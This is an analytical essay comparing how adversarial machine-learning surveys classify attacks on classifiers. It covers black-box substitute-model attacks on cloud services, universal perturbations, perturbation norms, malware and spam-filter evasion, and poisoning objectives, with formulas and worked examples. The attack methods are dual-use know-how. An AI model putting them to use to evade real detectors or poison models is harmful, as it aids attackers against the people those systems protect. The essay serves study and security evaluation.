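$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla F_{\tilde{O}(x)}(x)) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

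The attacker copies each image in the training set and changes every pixel of the copy by $\lambda$, in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's score for the image's label. The target's answers are most useful for training the substitute in these regions. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Because the attacker trained the substitute, they know its weights and can use the fast gradient sign method on it, then send the resulting images to the target.

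Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained deep networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy without revealing anything about its design. Starting from 150 other MNIST digits, they trained a substitute that was only 81.20% accurate, yet the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. They repeated the attack with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, in case the first set had been too similar to the target's training data. The substitute's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the examples, so a substitute evidently doesn't have to be very accurate for the attack to work.

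In the follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries and a logistic regression model as the substitute, they achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon and 88.94% on Google. Amazon's rate is higher than MetaMind's partly because Amazon's service, they found, also used logistic regression. In their other tests, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred from one logistic regression model to another. With a deep network as the substitute and the same 800 queries, the rate on Amazon was 87.44%.

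The researchers had trained all of these targets through their own accounts on small greyscale images of digits, so the rates don't measure how vulnerable a present-day commercial service is. But the researchers showed in 2016 that hiding a model's weights was not enough to protect it.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an adaptive black-box attack, because the attacker chooses each batch of queries in the light of earlier answers. They compare it to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which a code-breaker can have any message encrypted. A non-adaptive attacker makes no queries but has data from the same source as the training data. A strict black-box attacker can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs, without choosing the inputs, like a code-breaker who has come across some messages along with their encrypted versions. (Later authors divide black-box attacks by technique.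 *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), for example, separates attacks that use scores, attacks that use only the final decision, and attacks that go through another model.)

The three categories are useful, but Chakraborty and colleagues add that a black-box attacker does not try to learn the target's parameters. That is wrong for model extraction, since Florian Tramèr and colleagues used black-box queries to learn a target's parameters.

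### Is zero knowledge really zero?

Biggio and Roli cite the MetaMind attack as one of several said to work without substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data. They consider this claim misleading. An attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and has to know roughly which features it uses, because otherwise no change to the input would have any effect.

Their example is malware detection. Some detectors run a program and monitor its behaviour (dynamic analysis), while others inspect the code without running it. If an attacker adds instructions that never execute, a detector that inspects the code may classify the program differently, but one that uses dynamic analysis won't. The attacker therefore "knows (or has to get to know)" which kind of detector it is.

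The words in brackets matter because an attacker whose extra instructions never change the verdict learns something about the features from that failure, and can try changing the program's behaviour instead. The example therefore shows that the attacker needs knowledge of the features at some point, but not necessarily at the start. Queries can supply some of it, though making them takes effort. In the SoK, Papernot and colleagues suggest comparing black-box attacks by the number of queries and by how much information each answer contains. The white-box, grey-box and black-box labels include neither measure.

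Biggio and Roli make a similar but less convincing argument about training data. Anyone who uses a network that distinguishes between animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals, and knowing this adds almost nothing to knowing the task. Whether an attacker has thousands of labelled pictures matters more, though the MetaMind attack needed only 100 home-made ones to start with.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In the MetaMind paper, Papernot and colleagues concede that the attacker needs "some partial knowledge" of the input and the expected output, such as that the target classifies images. They claim only that the attacker has no knowledge of the model's internals or its training data. So "zero knowledge" is a poor name for the scenario, as Biggio and Roli argue, although they still use it.

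Their argument also causes trouble for their own categories. They say that an attacker of an image network knows that the features are the pixels. In that case $\hat{\mathcal{X}}$ becomes $\mathcal{X}$, and

$$\theta_{ZK} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w}) = \theta_{LK\text{-}SL}$$

For image classifiers, a black-box attack is the same as a grey-box attack with a surrogate learner, unless the system processes the images in a way the attacker doesn't know. Biggio and Roli cite the MetaMind paper under both headings. The distinction works better for malware, where the features can be secret.

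### The SoK's grid of attacks at inference

Papernot and colleagues also sort published inference-time attacks into a grid. Its rows combine the attacker's knowledge of the model, access to the model's input and output, and access to training data. Its columns are five aims: any wrong output, a chosen wrong output, membership inference, extraction of training data and extraction of the model. The numbers below show how many works the 2018 version lists in each cell.

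| Knowledge of model | Access to input and output | Access to training data | Any wrong output | Chosen wrong output | Membership | Training data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | No | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| White-box | Through pipeline only | No | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Black-box | Yes | No | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Black-box | Input only | Yes | 3 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Black-box | Input only | No | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
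| Black-box | Through pipeline only | No | 1 | – | – | – | – |

Fourteen of the grid's thirty cells are empty. Some have to be, since a white-box attacker who already has the parameters has no reason to extract the model. Others reflected the state of research, such as the cell for a black-box attacker who has no training data and wants a specific wrong output, which was empty in the 2016 version. By 2018, researchers had filled it by making adversarial examples that fool several substitute models at once.

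According to the accompanying text, attackers in the "Input only" rows still see the target's label, but not the probabilities. The MetaMind attack, which is in one of these rows, depends entirely on the target's labels. "Output" in the heading must therefore mean the full list of probabilities.

The column for training data is harder to reconcile with the SoK's own definitions. Under those definitions, an attacker with information about the original training data is white-box, yet the grid has a row of black-box attackers with access to training data, and every white-box row has "No" in that column. That black-box row includes the PDF evasion attack by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, in which, according to the SoK's text, the attacker has surrogate data. If the column also covers surrogate data, the contradiction mostly disappears, because surrogate data is only similar to the original data.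 The 2016 version supports this reading, because there Papernot and colleagues described black-box access as the ability to query the model "or collecting a surrogate training dataset". They dropped those words from the published version, which makes its grid harder to understand.

The grid improves on the definitions by recording knowledge of the model and access to data separately, as Biggio and Roli do, so having data doesn't by itself change the attacker's label. But it has only one column for the model, so it doesn't distinguish an attacker who knows only the architecture from one who also has the weights.

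### A hard case: the architecture without the weights

The surveys use different names for an attack by someone who knows a model's architecture but has not seen its weights or training data. For example, a company might announce that its photo classifier uses a well-known published architecture. An attacker could then download a public collection of similar photographs, train a network of the same design on them, make adversarial examples against that network, and submit them to the company's classifier.

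| Source | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, definition | White-box | The attacker has some information about the model |
| Papernot and colleagues, grid | Probably black-box | The attack resembles others in the black-box row with training data |
| Yuan and colleagues | Neither | The attacker knows less than everything and more than the outputs |
| Biggio and Roli | Grey-box | The attacker has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ |
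| Akhtar and Mian | Black-box | The attacker doesn't know the weights |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Closest to non-adaptive black-box | The attacker has similar data and makes no queries, but also knows the architecture |

An experiment in *Transferability in Machine Learning* comes close to this situation. Papernot and colleagues split MNIST into five separate sets of 10,000 digits and trained a network of the same design on each. They tuned their adversarial examples until the network they were attacking misclassified nearly all of them. When they tried the same examples on the other four networks, at least 49% still worked. An attacker who has the weights can expect to do much better than one who has only the architecture and similar data. Calling both white-box hides this difference, so Biggio and Roli's label is the most informative for this case.

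Knowing the architecture may also help an attacker less than it seems. In the MetaMind paper, Papernot and colleagues tried nine different substitute architectures against one target, and between 43.48% and 75.74% of the adversarial examples transferred. They describe the effect of the architecture as limited, though a 32-point range is large. But the biggest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers, which look for local patterns and are standard in image recognition. An attacker who knows that the target classifies images would include such layers anyway, so knowing the task alone provides much of the benefit of knowing the architecture.

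The disagreement over labels matters to anyone who reads that a classifier "resists black-box attacks". The testers may have used Akhtar and Mian's definition, which allows the simulated attacker to know the whole design except the weights, or Yuan and colleagues' definition, under which the attacker sees only outputs. A test of the second kind is much weaker evidence that the classifier would resist an attacker who has read about its design in the company's announcement.

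The term "grey-box" hasn't solved the problem, because later papers define it differently. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a grey-box attacker uses partial knowledge of the model's structure, which is close to Biggio and Roli's meaning. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), grey-box attacks are ones that transfer from one model to another, a definition that would include the MetaMind attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* allows a grey-box attacker to know the architecture, the parameters and the training data, but not the model's defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) also distinguishes grey-box from white-box attackers by whether they know the defence. By that standard, the person who took the weights from a phone could be a grey-box attacker, but the one who knows only the architecture knows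 too little to be one.

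## Which inputs, which errors, and how large a change

In the Berkeley group's scheme, a targeted attack aims at particular inputs or users, while in most papers on deep networks it aims for a particular wrong answer. The surveys of 2017 and 2018 use "targeted" in both senses. They also add their own axes, which mostly describe the altered input and the algorithm that produced it.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

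Yuan and colleagues switch from the old meaning to the new one without comment. They use the old one when summarizing the Berkeley group's specificity axis, but their own axis, adversarial specificity, classifies attacks by output. Targeted attacks "misguide deep neural networks to a specific class", while non-targeted attacks can produce any class except the original one. Serban and colleagues also define targeted attacks by the output, as do Akhtar and Mian.

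Biggio and Roli separate the choice of inputs from the choice of errors. Attack specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker wants a specific set of samples misclassified, to indiscriminate, where the attacker wants any sample misclassified. Error specificity is "specific" if the attacker wants a sample assigned to one chosen class, and "generic" if any wrong class will do. They note in a footnote that *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the second distinction. They reject that usage because older work had already given both words a different meaning.

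Face recognition can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose a company's cameras identify everyone who enters its building:

| | Specific error | Generic error |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A burglar wears glasses that make the system take him for the director | A burglar wears glasses that make the system take him for anyone but himself |
| Indiscriminate | A gang sells glasses that make any wearer pass as the director | A protester hands out glasses that make the system misidentify any wearer |

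Yuan and colleagues call the first burglar's aim impersonation and the second burglar's aim dodging. They report that wearers of the printed glasses made by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues succeeded at dodging more than 80% of the time, while their success at impersonation depended on whom they were trying to impersonate. Both attacks in the left column are targeted in the newer sense, and both attacks in the top row are targeted in the older sense. Passing as the director is targeted in both senses, so readers can't tell from an example like this one which meaning an author intends.

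Generic errors are easier to cause than specific ones. An attacker who wants a network to misread a handwritten 7 can choose whichever of the nine wrong digits needs the smallest change. One method that Yuan and colleagues describe runs several attacks with different target classes and keeps the result with the smallest perturbation. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that examples meant to cause any error also transferred to a second network much more often than examples meant to cause a chosen one.

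Some errors are more useful to an attacker than others. Akhtar and Mian note that aiming for a random class may only change a network's output from one breed of dog to another. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues instead aimed for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

Yuan and colleagues say that targeted and non-targeted attacks are equivalent in binary classification, because the attacker has only one wrong class to aim for. Their specificity axis therefore doesn't distinguish between attacks on most spam and malware filters. Their table of applications still lists all five malware detection studies as targeted, though "non-targeted" would have been just as accurate.

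The older axis still works with two classes. It matters to a defender because a spammer who is willing to send any message that gets through can give up on the difficult ones.

### One change for many inputs

Most attacks on image classifiers compute a new perturbation for every image, but Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, could change a network's classification. Yuan and colleagues made this distinction one axis of their survey and called it perturbation scope. Individual attacks "generate different perturbations for each clean input", while universal attacks create one perturbation for the whole dataset.

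In Akhtar and Mian's formulation, a perturbation $\rho$ is universal for a classifier $f$ if

$$\Pr_{x}\bigl(f(x+\rho) \neq f(x)\bigr) \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \rho \rVert_p \le \xi$$

where $x$ is a randomly drawn clean image, $\delta$ is the fooling ratio the attacker requires, and $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern. The definition counts changed answers, not wrong ones, so a pattern gets credit even if it happens to correct a mistake. Akhtar and Mian add that, strictly speaking, such a perturbation is only "$(\delta, \xi)$-universal", because a pattern that meets one pair of values may fail another.

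To find the pattern, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with all zeros and went through a set of training images. For each image, they used their earlier method, DeepFool, to estimate the smallest addition to the current pattern that would push the image across the nearest class boundary. They added this to the pattern, shrank the result if it exceeded the size limit, and repeated the process until the pattern changed the network's answers on enough images. According to Akhtar and Mian, patterns with a norm limited to 4% of an image's norm changed about 80% or more of a network's answers, and 2,000 training images were enough to find a pattern that changed 50%.

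The same patterns often worked on other networks too, especially those with a similar architecture. Serban and colleagues based their definition on this transfer between networks. They called an attack universal if it produces an input that "can work against *all* models", and specific if it fools one model. Akhtar and Mian had earlier stated that "universal" means image-agnostic and does not refer to transfer.

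Serban and colleagues mark only one of the 22 attacks in their catalogue as universal, the one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. This label agrees with the other surveys, but the definition doesn't explain it. The same table marks the substitute-model attack as specific, although that attack works only because its examples transfer from one model to another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists "universal" among the field's common terms in the image-agnostic sense. It also defines "targeted" by the output, so Biggio and Roli's footnote had not settled the meaning of that term.

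Scope describes the perturbation, whereas the Berkeley group's specificity axis describes the attacker's aim. The two can look alike because a universal perturbation works on many inputs. But the gang in the table above could compute a different pattern for each customer and still be indiscriminate. Conversely, a burglar needs glasses that work at different angles and in different light. Sharif and colleagues optimised their glasses over a set of face images, and Yuan and colleagues classify the attack as universal. If all the images show the same wearer, such an attack is universal in scope and targeted in the older sense.

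The main advantage of a universal perturbation is that the attacker doesn't have to compute anything new when the input changes, which makes the attack easier to use outside the laboratory. Universal perturbations can also cause specific errors. Sayantan Sarkar and colleagues designed a method called UPSET that produces one pattern for each class. Adding the "cat" pattern to a picture of anything else is supposed to make the network classify it as a cat.

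### How large is a change?

Yuan and colleagues divide limits on the perturbation into two kinds. An "optimized" attack makes the perturbation as small as it can, while a "constraint" attack only keeps it small enough. Either way, the attacker needs a measure of size, and the usual choice is a norm. If $\eta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel of an image with $n$ pixels, then

$$\lVert \eta \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\eta_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

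Three versions of the $\ell_p$ distance are common. $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, and $\ell_0$ is the number of pixels that changed. $\ell_0$ is called a distance like the others, although it does not follow from the $\ell_p$ formula.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on which of these measures is used. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an $\ell_0$ of 784, an $\ell_2$ of 2.8 and an $\ell_\infty$ of 0.1. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three. The second change is smaller by the first two measures but ten times larger by the third.

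The choice also affects what the altered image looks like. Biggio and Roli write that attacks limited by $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ look like a slight blur over the whole picture. An $\ell_1$ limit, which applies to the sum of the absolute changes, concentrates the attack on a few pixels and produces something like salt-and-pepper noise. In the extreme case, Jiawei Su and colleagues changed one pixel per image. Akhtar and Mian report that this fooled three networks on 70.97% of the tested images.

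Norms are only a rough guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left may change nearly every pixel value, but the picture looks the same. Andras Rozsa and colleagues proposed a measure called PASS that first aligns the altered image with the original and then compares their brightness, contrast and structure. Yuan and colleagues describe PASS as consistent with human perception, but the only attack in their table that uses it is the one Rozsa and colleagues introduced with it.

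The same $\ell_2$ value can also mean different things in different experiments. Biggio and Roli report that in tests on the iCub robot's vision system, changes became barely visible only above an $\ell_2$ of 150 to 200. They warn that these values depend on image size.

### Steps, benchmarks and families of algorithm

Yuan and colleagues separate one-time from iterative attacks on an axis they call attack frequency. The name is misleading because it refers to how often the algorithm updates the example, not how often anyone attacks the system. Akhtar and Mian call the same division one-shot or iterative. Sixteen of the eighteen attacks in Yuan and colleagues' main table are iterative. The extra steps don't always help. When Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images, the perturbations from the single-step method survived better than those from iterative methods.

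"Iterative" also covers very different amounts of work. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient for all pixels at once. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues designed ZOO, an attack for someone who sees only the output scores. It estimates the gradient one value at a time, by nudging that value up and down by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

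where $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. ZOO reduces the work by updating randomly selected values, but it remains expensive. For an attacker who pays for each query, or who fears that the service will notice them, this difference matters more than the one between one step and many.

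The third dimension of Yuan and colleagues' taxonomy, after threat model and perturbation, is the benchmark, meaning the datasets and networks used to test an attack. They consider MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny colour photographs) too easy to attack and defend, and recommend ImageNet. Knowing the benchmark helps in judging the evidence behind an attack, but it is an odd way to classify attacks because the same algorithm changes class whenever someone tries it on another dataset.

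Akhtar and Mian compare twelve attacks in a table with six columns:

- black-box or white-box
- targeted or non-targeted
- image-specific or universal
- the norm that limits the perturbation
- one-shot or iterative
- strength, in asterisks

The survey bases its strength rating on an "impression from the reviewed literature" and doesn't explain how it weighs success rate against visibility or knowledge of the model. The one-pixel attack has the lowest rating. Its success rate may justify that, but the attack is strong in other respects because it changes only one pixel and doesn't need the network's weights. The rating is best read as an expert opinion on which attacks to try first.

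Serban and colleagues instead begin by asking whether an attack modifies a real input or generates one from noise. They then divide attacks by technique. Optimisation attacks search efficiently for an adversarial example, and sensitivity attacks exploit the features to which the output is most sensitive. Some attacks use only geometric transformations, such as rotating the image. Others use a generative model, a network trained to produce adversarial inputs. Further columns record whether the attack is targeted or non-targeted, whether it is single-shot or iterative, what the attacker knows, and whether the attack is specific or universal.

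The category for geometric transformations is an improvement, because a slight rotation can be large by any of the usual norms and still look harmless. The boundary between optimisation and sensitivity is harder to defend, because it puts the same algorithm in both categories. Serban and colleagues list the projected gradient attack of Aleksander Madry and colleagues under optimisation, and Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method under sensitivity. But Madry and colleagues had recognised the basic iterative method as the $\ell_\infty$ version of projected gradient descent.

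### Three attacks on the new axes

The fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, is the simplest attack to classify. Its perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\varepsilon$ and, if all $n$ pixels change, an $\ell_2$ norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Because the $\ell_2$ norm grows with the number of pixels, $\ell_2$ values are hard to compare across image sizes.

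Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the network give a chosen answer. It minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for not yet reaching that answer, trying different weights for the penalty to balance the two. The attack has a version for each of the three common norms. The $\ell_0$ version repeatedly stops changing the pixels that matter least, until too few remain to fool the network. The $\ell_\infty$ version penalises any change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds.

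The surveys classify these two attacks and the universal perturbation as follows:

| Axis | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, Yuan and colleagues | Non-targeted | Targeted | Non-targeted |
| Error, Akhtar and Mian | Targeted | Targeted | Non-targeted |
| Error, Serban and colleagues | Non-targeted | Either | Non-targeted |
| Scope, Yuan and colleagues | Individual | Individual | Universal |
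| Steps, all three surveys | One | Many | Many |
| Limitation, Yuan and colleagues | None | Optimized | Optimized |
| Measurement, Yuan and colleagues | Element-wise | $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ |
| Norm, Akhtar and Mian | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ |
| Technique, Serban and colleagues | Sensitivity | Optimisation | Optimisation |
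| Datasets, Yuan and colleagues | MNIST, ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | ImageNet |

Akhtar and Mian label the fast gradient sign method "targeted", which looks like a mistake. The attacker moves the input away from its correct label without choosing which wrong label it receives, and this matches their own definition of non-targeted. Their row for Szegedy and colleagues' original attack is also doubtful. They list the norm as $\ell_\infty$ and the attack as one-shot, but the formula they print minimises $\ell_2$, and the other two surveys list the attack as iterative.

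A targeted version of the fast gradient sign method does exist, and it requires only two small edits. The attacker replaces the correct label with the desired label $y'$ and reverses the sign, so the altered image is

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(w, x, y')\bigr)$$

where $J$ is again the training cost and $w$ the network's weights. Since the same algorithm can serve either aim, error specificity is really a property of how someone uses an algorithm. Serban and colleagues acknowledge this for the Carlini–Wagner attack by listing it as both.

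Yuan and colleagues also make small errors when they classify two of the period's best-known attacks by limitation. They put the fast gradient sign method under "none", a category their text does not define, although $\varepsilon$ limits the change to every pixel. They call the universal perturbation "optimized", but the condition they give for it only requires its norm to stay below a fixed value, which is their definition of "constraint". The "optimized" label has some basis, because the steps inside the algorithm do involve minimisation.

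### Malware that must still run

Lowd and Meek measured the effort needed to attack a spam filter by counting the words the spammer had to add and the test messages the spammer had to send. In the deep-learning surveys, the nearest equivalents are the norm of the perturbation and the number of steps.

A norm can also measure how much a spammer changes a message. If each feature records whether a word is present, $\ell_0$ is the number of words added or removed. Biggio and Roli recall that early attackers changed the words with the largest weights first, to change few words and keep the message readable. But $\ell_0$ counts adding "meeting" and removing "watch" as one change each, even though a spammer who sells watches loses nothing by adding "meeting" and might defeat the purpose of the message by removing "watch".

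Malware makes the problem worse, because a malicious program that crashes is useless to its author. The constraints in Biggio and Roli's model of the attacker's capability cover such cases, sometimes as a lower and an upper bound on every feature:

$$x_{\mathrm{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\mathrm{ub}}$$

Suppose a detector counts three kinds of instruction in a program, and the counts are $(4, 0, 7)$. The attacker can safely insert instructions that never execute, but removing existing ones might break the program. The analyst therefore sets the lower bound for each count to its current value. The attacker may then submit $(6, 0, 7)$ but not $(2, 0, 7)$, although both are at distance 2 from the original in every $\ell_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$. To prevent any change to a feature, the analyst sets both of its bounds to its current value.

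Yuan and colleagues' axes don't cover limits on the kinds of changes an attacker can make. In their table of applications, the entries for perturbation limitation and measurement are "N/A" for four of the five malware studies. They describe the permitted modifications only in the text, although these largely determine what each attack can achieve. Weilin Xu and colleagues changed the internal structure of PDF files using genetic programming, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the most promising. Hyrum Anderson and colleagues defined a set of modifications to Windows programs and trained a system by reinforcement learning to choose among them.

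Attacks on text have the same problem. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph and fooled all sixteen reading-comprehension models they tested. The added sentence could not change the correct answer, and people had to fix errors in the generated sentences. Yuan and colleagues mention this human labour as a drawback, but the table again lists "N/A" for both the limit and the measure.

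Serban and colleagues are the most critical of small perturbations as a security requirement. They point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover or remove the sign, and they call the requirement confusing unless a realistic scenario justifies it. They offer one possible justification, that an inconspicuous attack may work for longer before anyone detects it. Yet their catalogue has no column for cost, and they deliberately leave out limits on the attacker's computing power.

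Researchers had good reason to prefer norms. Anyone can calculate a norm from two images, so researchers can compare algorithms without agreeing on who the attacker is or what the attacker wants. Checking whether an altered program still works, or whether a spam message still advertises its product, requires a separate test for each application. Using norms instead was reasonable for research on photographs from public datasets, where nobody has specified a real attacker.

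Limiting only the norm of a change is a poor way to test a malware detector. The tester may produce feature vectors that fool the detector but correspond to no working program, and so overestimate the danger. If the limit is small, the test will also miss an attacker who pads a file with thousands of unused instructions. Nobody looks at the file, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small.

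## How each survey defined an attack mathematically

Yuan and colleagues define an adversarial example by the smallest change to an input that makes the attack succeed. A spammer attacking this way might alter a message as little as possible. Biggio and Roli assume that the attacker pursues an objective as far as the permitted changes allow, so a spammer might use the whole allowance to be surer that the message gets through. Papernot and colleagues start from the distribution of data that a model learns from and later receives. The choice of definition determines what a security test measures and which attacks it misses.

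### The smallest change that works

For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with label $l$, Yuan and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x') = l',\quad f(x) = l,\quad l \neq l',\quad x' \in [0,1]$$

The attacker looks for the nearest valid image to which the classifier gives a different label. (The last condition keeps pixel values in range. The survey prints it as $x' \neq [0,1]$, evidently a misprint.)

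The formula omits the image's true class. If the attacker adds enough ink to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the new image meets every condition in the formula, even though 8 is now the correct label. Yuan and colleagues rely on the perturbation being small to exclude such cases, and call small perturbation "a fundamental premise for adversarial examples".

They present the formula as a general description with variants, and some attacks in their catalogue differ considerably from it. Anh Nguyen and colleagues' meaningless images, which a network classified with at least 99.6% certainty, have no original $x$ from which to measure a distance. Jiawei Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack fixes the size of the change in advance and minimises the network's loss for the wrong label the attacker wants.

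The search for the smallest change that defeats a classifier is older than the work on deep networks. In a second paper of 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker could find the smallest change that gets a malicious input accepted, using a reasonable number of queries. They measured a change as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, so a spammer could treat some words as more valuable than others. Papernot and colleagues report that the search is feasible when features vary continuously but NP-hard when they are discrete, so no known method solves every discrete case efficiently.

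### An objective and a set of permitted changes

Biggio and Roli use a more general formula:

$$\mathcal{D}_c^\star \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)$$

The attacker starts with samples $\mathcal{D}_c$ and may alter them in any of the ways in $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$. The function $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the altered samples serve the attacker's goal, and $\theta$ is what the attacker knows. The formula therefore includes all three parts of the threat model, which are the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

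For evasion, the attacker alters one sample at a time. If $f_l(x')$ is the classifier's score for class $l$, and $k$ is the correct class, the attacker maximises

$$\Omega(x') = \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')$$

within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ from the original and any bounds on individual features. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives an image 0.6 for "stop", 0.3 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "yield". Then $\Omega$ is $-0.3$, and the attack succeeds once $\Omega$ becomes positive. The attacker doesn't stop there, but continues for as long as the allowance lasts. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class lets $k$ stand for that class and maximises $-\Omega$ instead.

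Poisoning fits the same formula, except that the attacker has to anticipate what the victim will learn:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, w^\star) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\star \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c', w)$$

The victim trains on clean data $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and the poisoned samples, and learns parameters $w^\star$. The attacker chooses the poisoned samples to maximise this model's loss on clean validation data. The 2012 attack on support vector machines is the case with a single poisoned sample. To cause particular errors, the attacker instead relabels the validation data with the desired wrong answers and minimises the loss on it.

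Poisoning is a nested problem that takes much more computation than evasion, because the attacker has to retrain the model each time the poisoned samples change. A common shortcut replaces the training step with the equations that hold at its solution. The shortcut becomes too slow and unstable for deep networks, so Biggio, Roli and other researchers developed a method that traces the training procedure backwards to compute the gradient.

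### A filter with two weights

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who did not have security testing in mind. Lowd and Meek's earlier work on spam filtering complicates this history, since it also looked for a minimal change. For a security test, Biggio and Roli think it more reasonable to assume that the attacker wants the classifier to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

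A small example shows why. Suppose a spam filter has two features with weights $w = (3, 4)$ and blocks any message with a positive score. An attacker's message scores 10. For a linear classifier like this, Yuan and colleagues give the smallest change that reaches the boundary as

$$\eta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w = -\frac{10}{25}\,(3, 4) = (-1.2,\, -1.6)$$

This change has length 2 and brings the score to 0, where the filter no longer blocks the message. An attacker with a budget of 3 who follows Biggio and Roli's definition moves the message further in the same direction, by $(-1.8, -2.4)$. Each unit of length lowers the score by 5, so the final score is $-5$.

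If the attacker knows the filter exactly, both changes work. An attacker who has only a surrogate will usually have some of the details wrong:

| The real filter | Score after a change of length 2 | Score after a change of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the attacker's estimate | 0 | −5 |
| Gives the message a score 1 higher | 1 | −4 |
| Has weights (4, 3) but also scores the message 10 | 0.4 | −4.4 |

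In the last two rows, the filter blocks the minimally altered message and passes the other one. A tester who tried only minimal changes on a surrogate might conclude that the filter is safe from attackers with limited knowledge. Biggio and Roli also cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to defeat several defences designed against minimal changes.

The two definitions are closer than this dispute suggests. The smallest change that brings the score down to $-5$ is again the change of length 3. More generally, the smallest change that brings the score down to $-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a safety margin, has length $(10 + \kappa)/5$, so every budget above 2 corresponds to some margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises size but includes a constant that sets this margin, although Yuan and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner set it to 0 in the original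 paper. Either formula can express whether the attacker leaves room for error, which is what matters for the test.

Biggio and Roli's definition is also flawed because it limits how much the attacker can change a spam email but doesn't penalize changes within that limit, even if they make the email less persuasive.

### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier at many attack strengths instead of one. A security evaluation curve plots the classifier's performance against attack strength. For evasion, strength is the largest permitted change to the input, and for poisoning it is the number of poisoned samples.

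Suppose the filter with weights (3, 4) gives five spam messages the scores 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30. The weights have length 5, so dividing the scores by 5 gives the messages' distances to the boundary: 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. A second filter, whose weights also have length 5, gives all five messages a score of 12.5, so each is 2.5 from the boundary.

| Largest permitted change | Spam the first filter blocks | Spam the second filter blocks |
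|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

The second filter is clearly better against an attacker with a budget of 2.25, although a tester who compared average distances would prefer the first, whose average is 3 rather than 2.5. Which filter is safer depends on how much a spammer can change without spoiling the message, and the average doesn't measure that.

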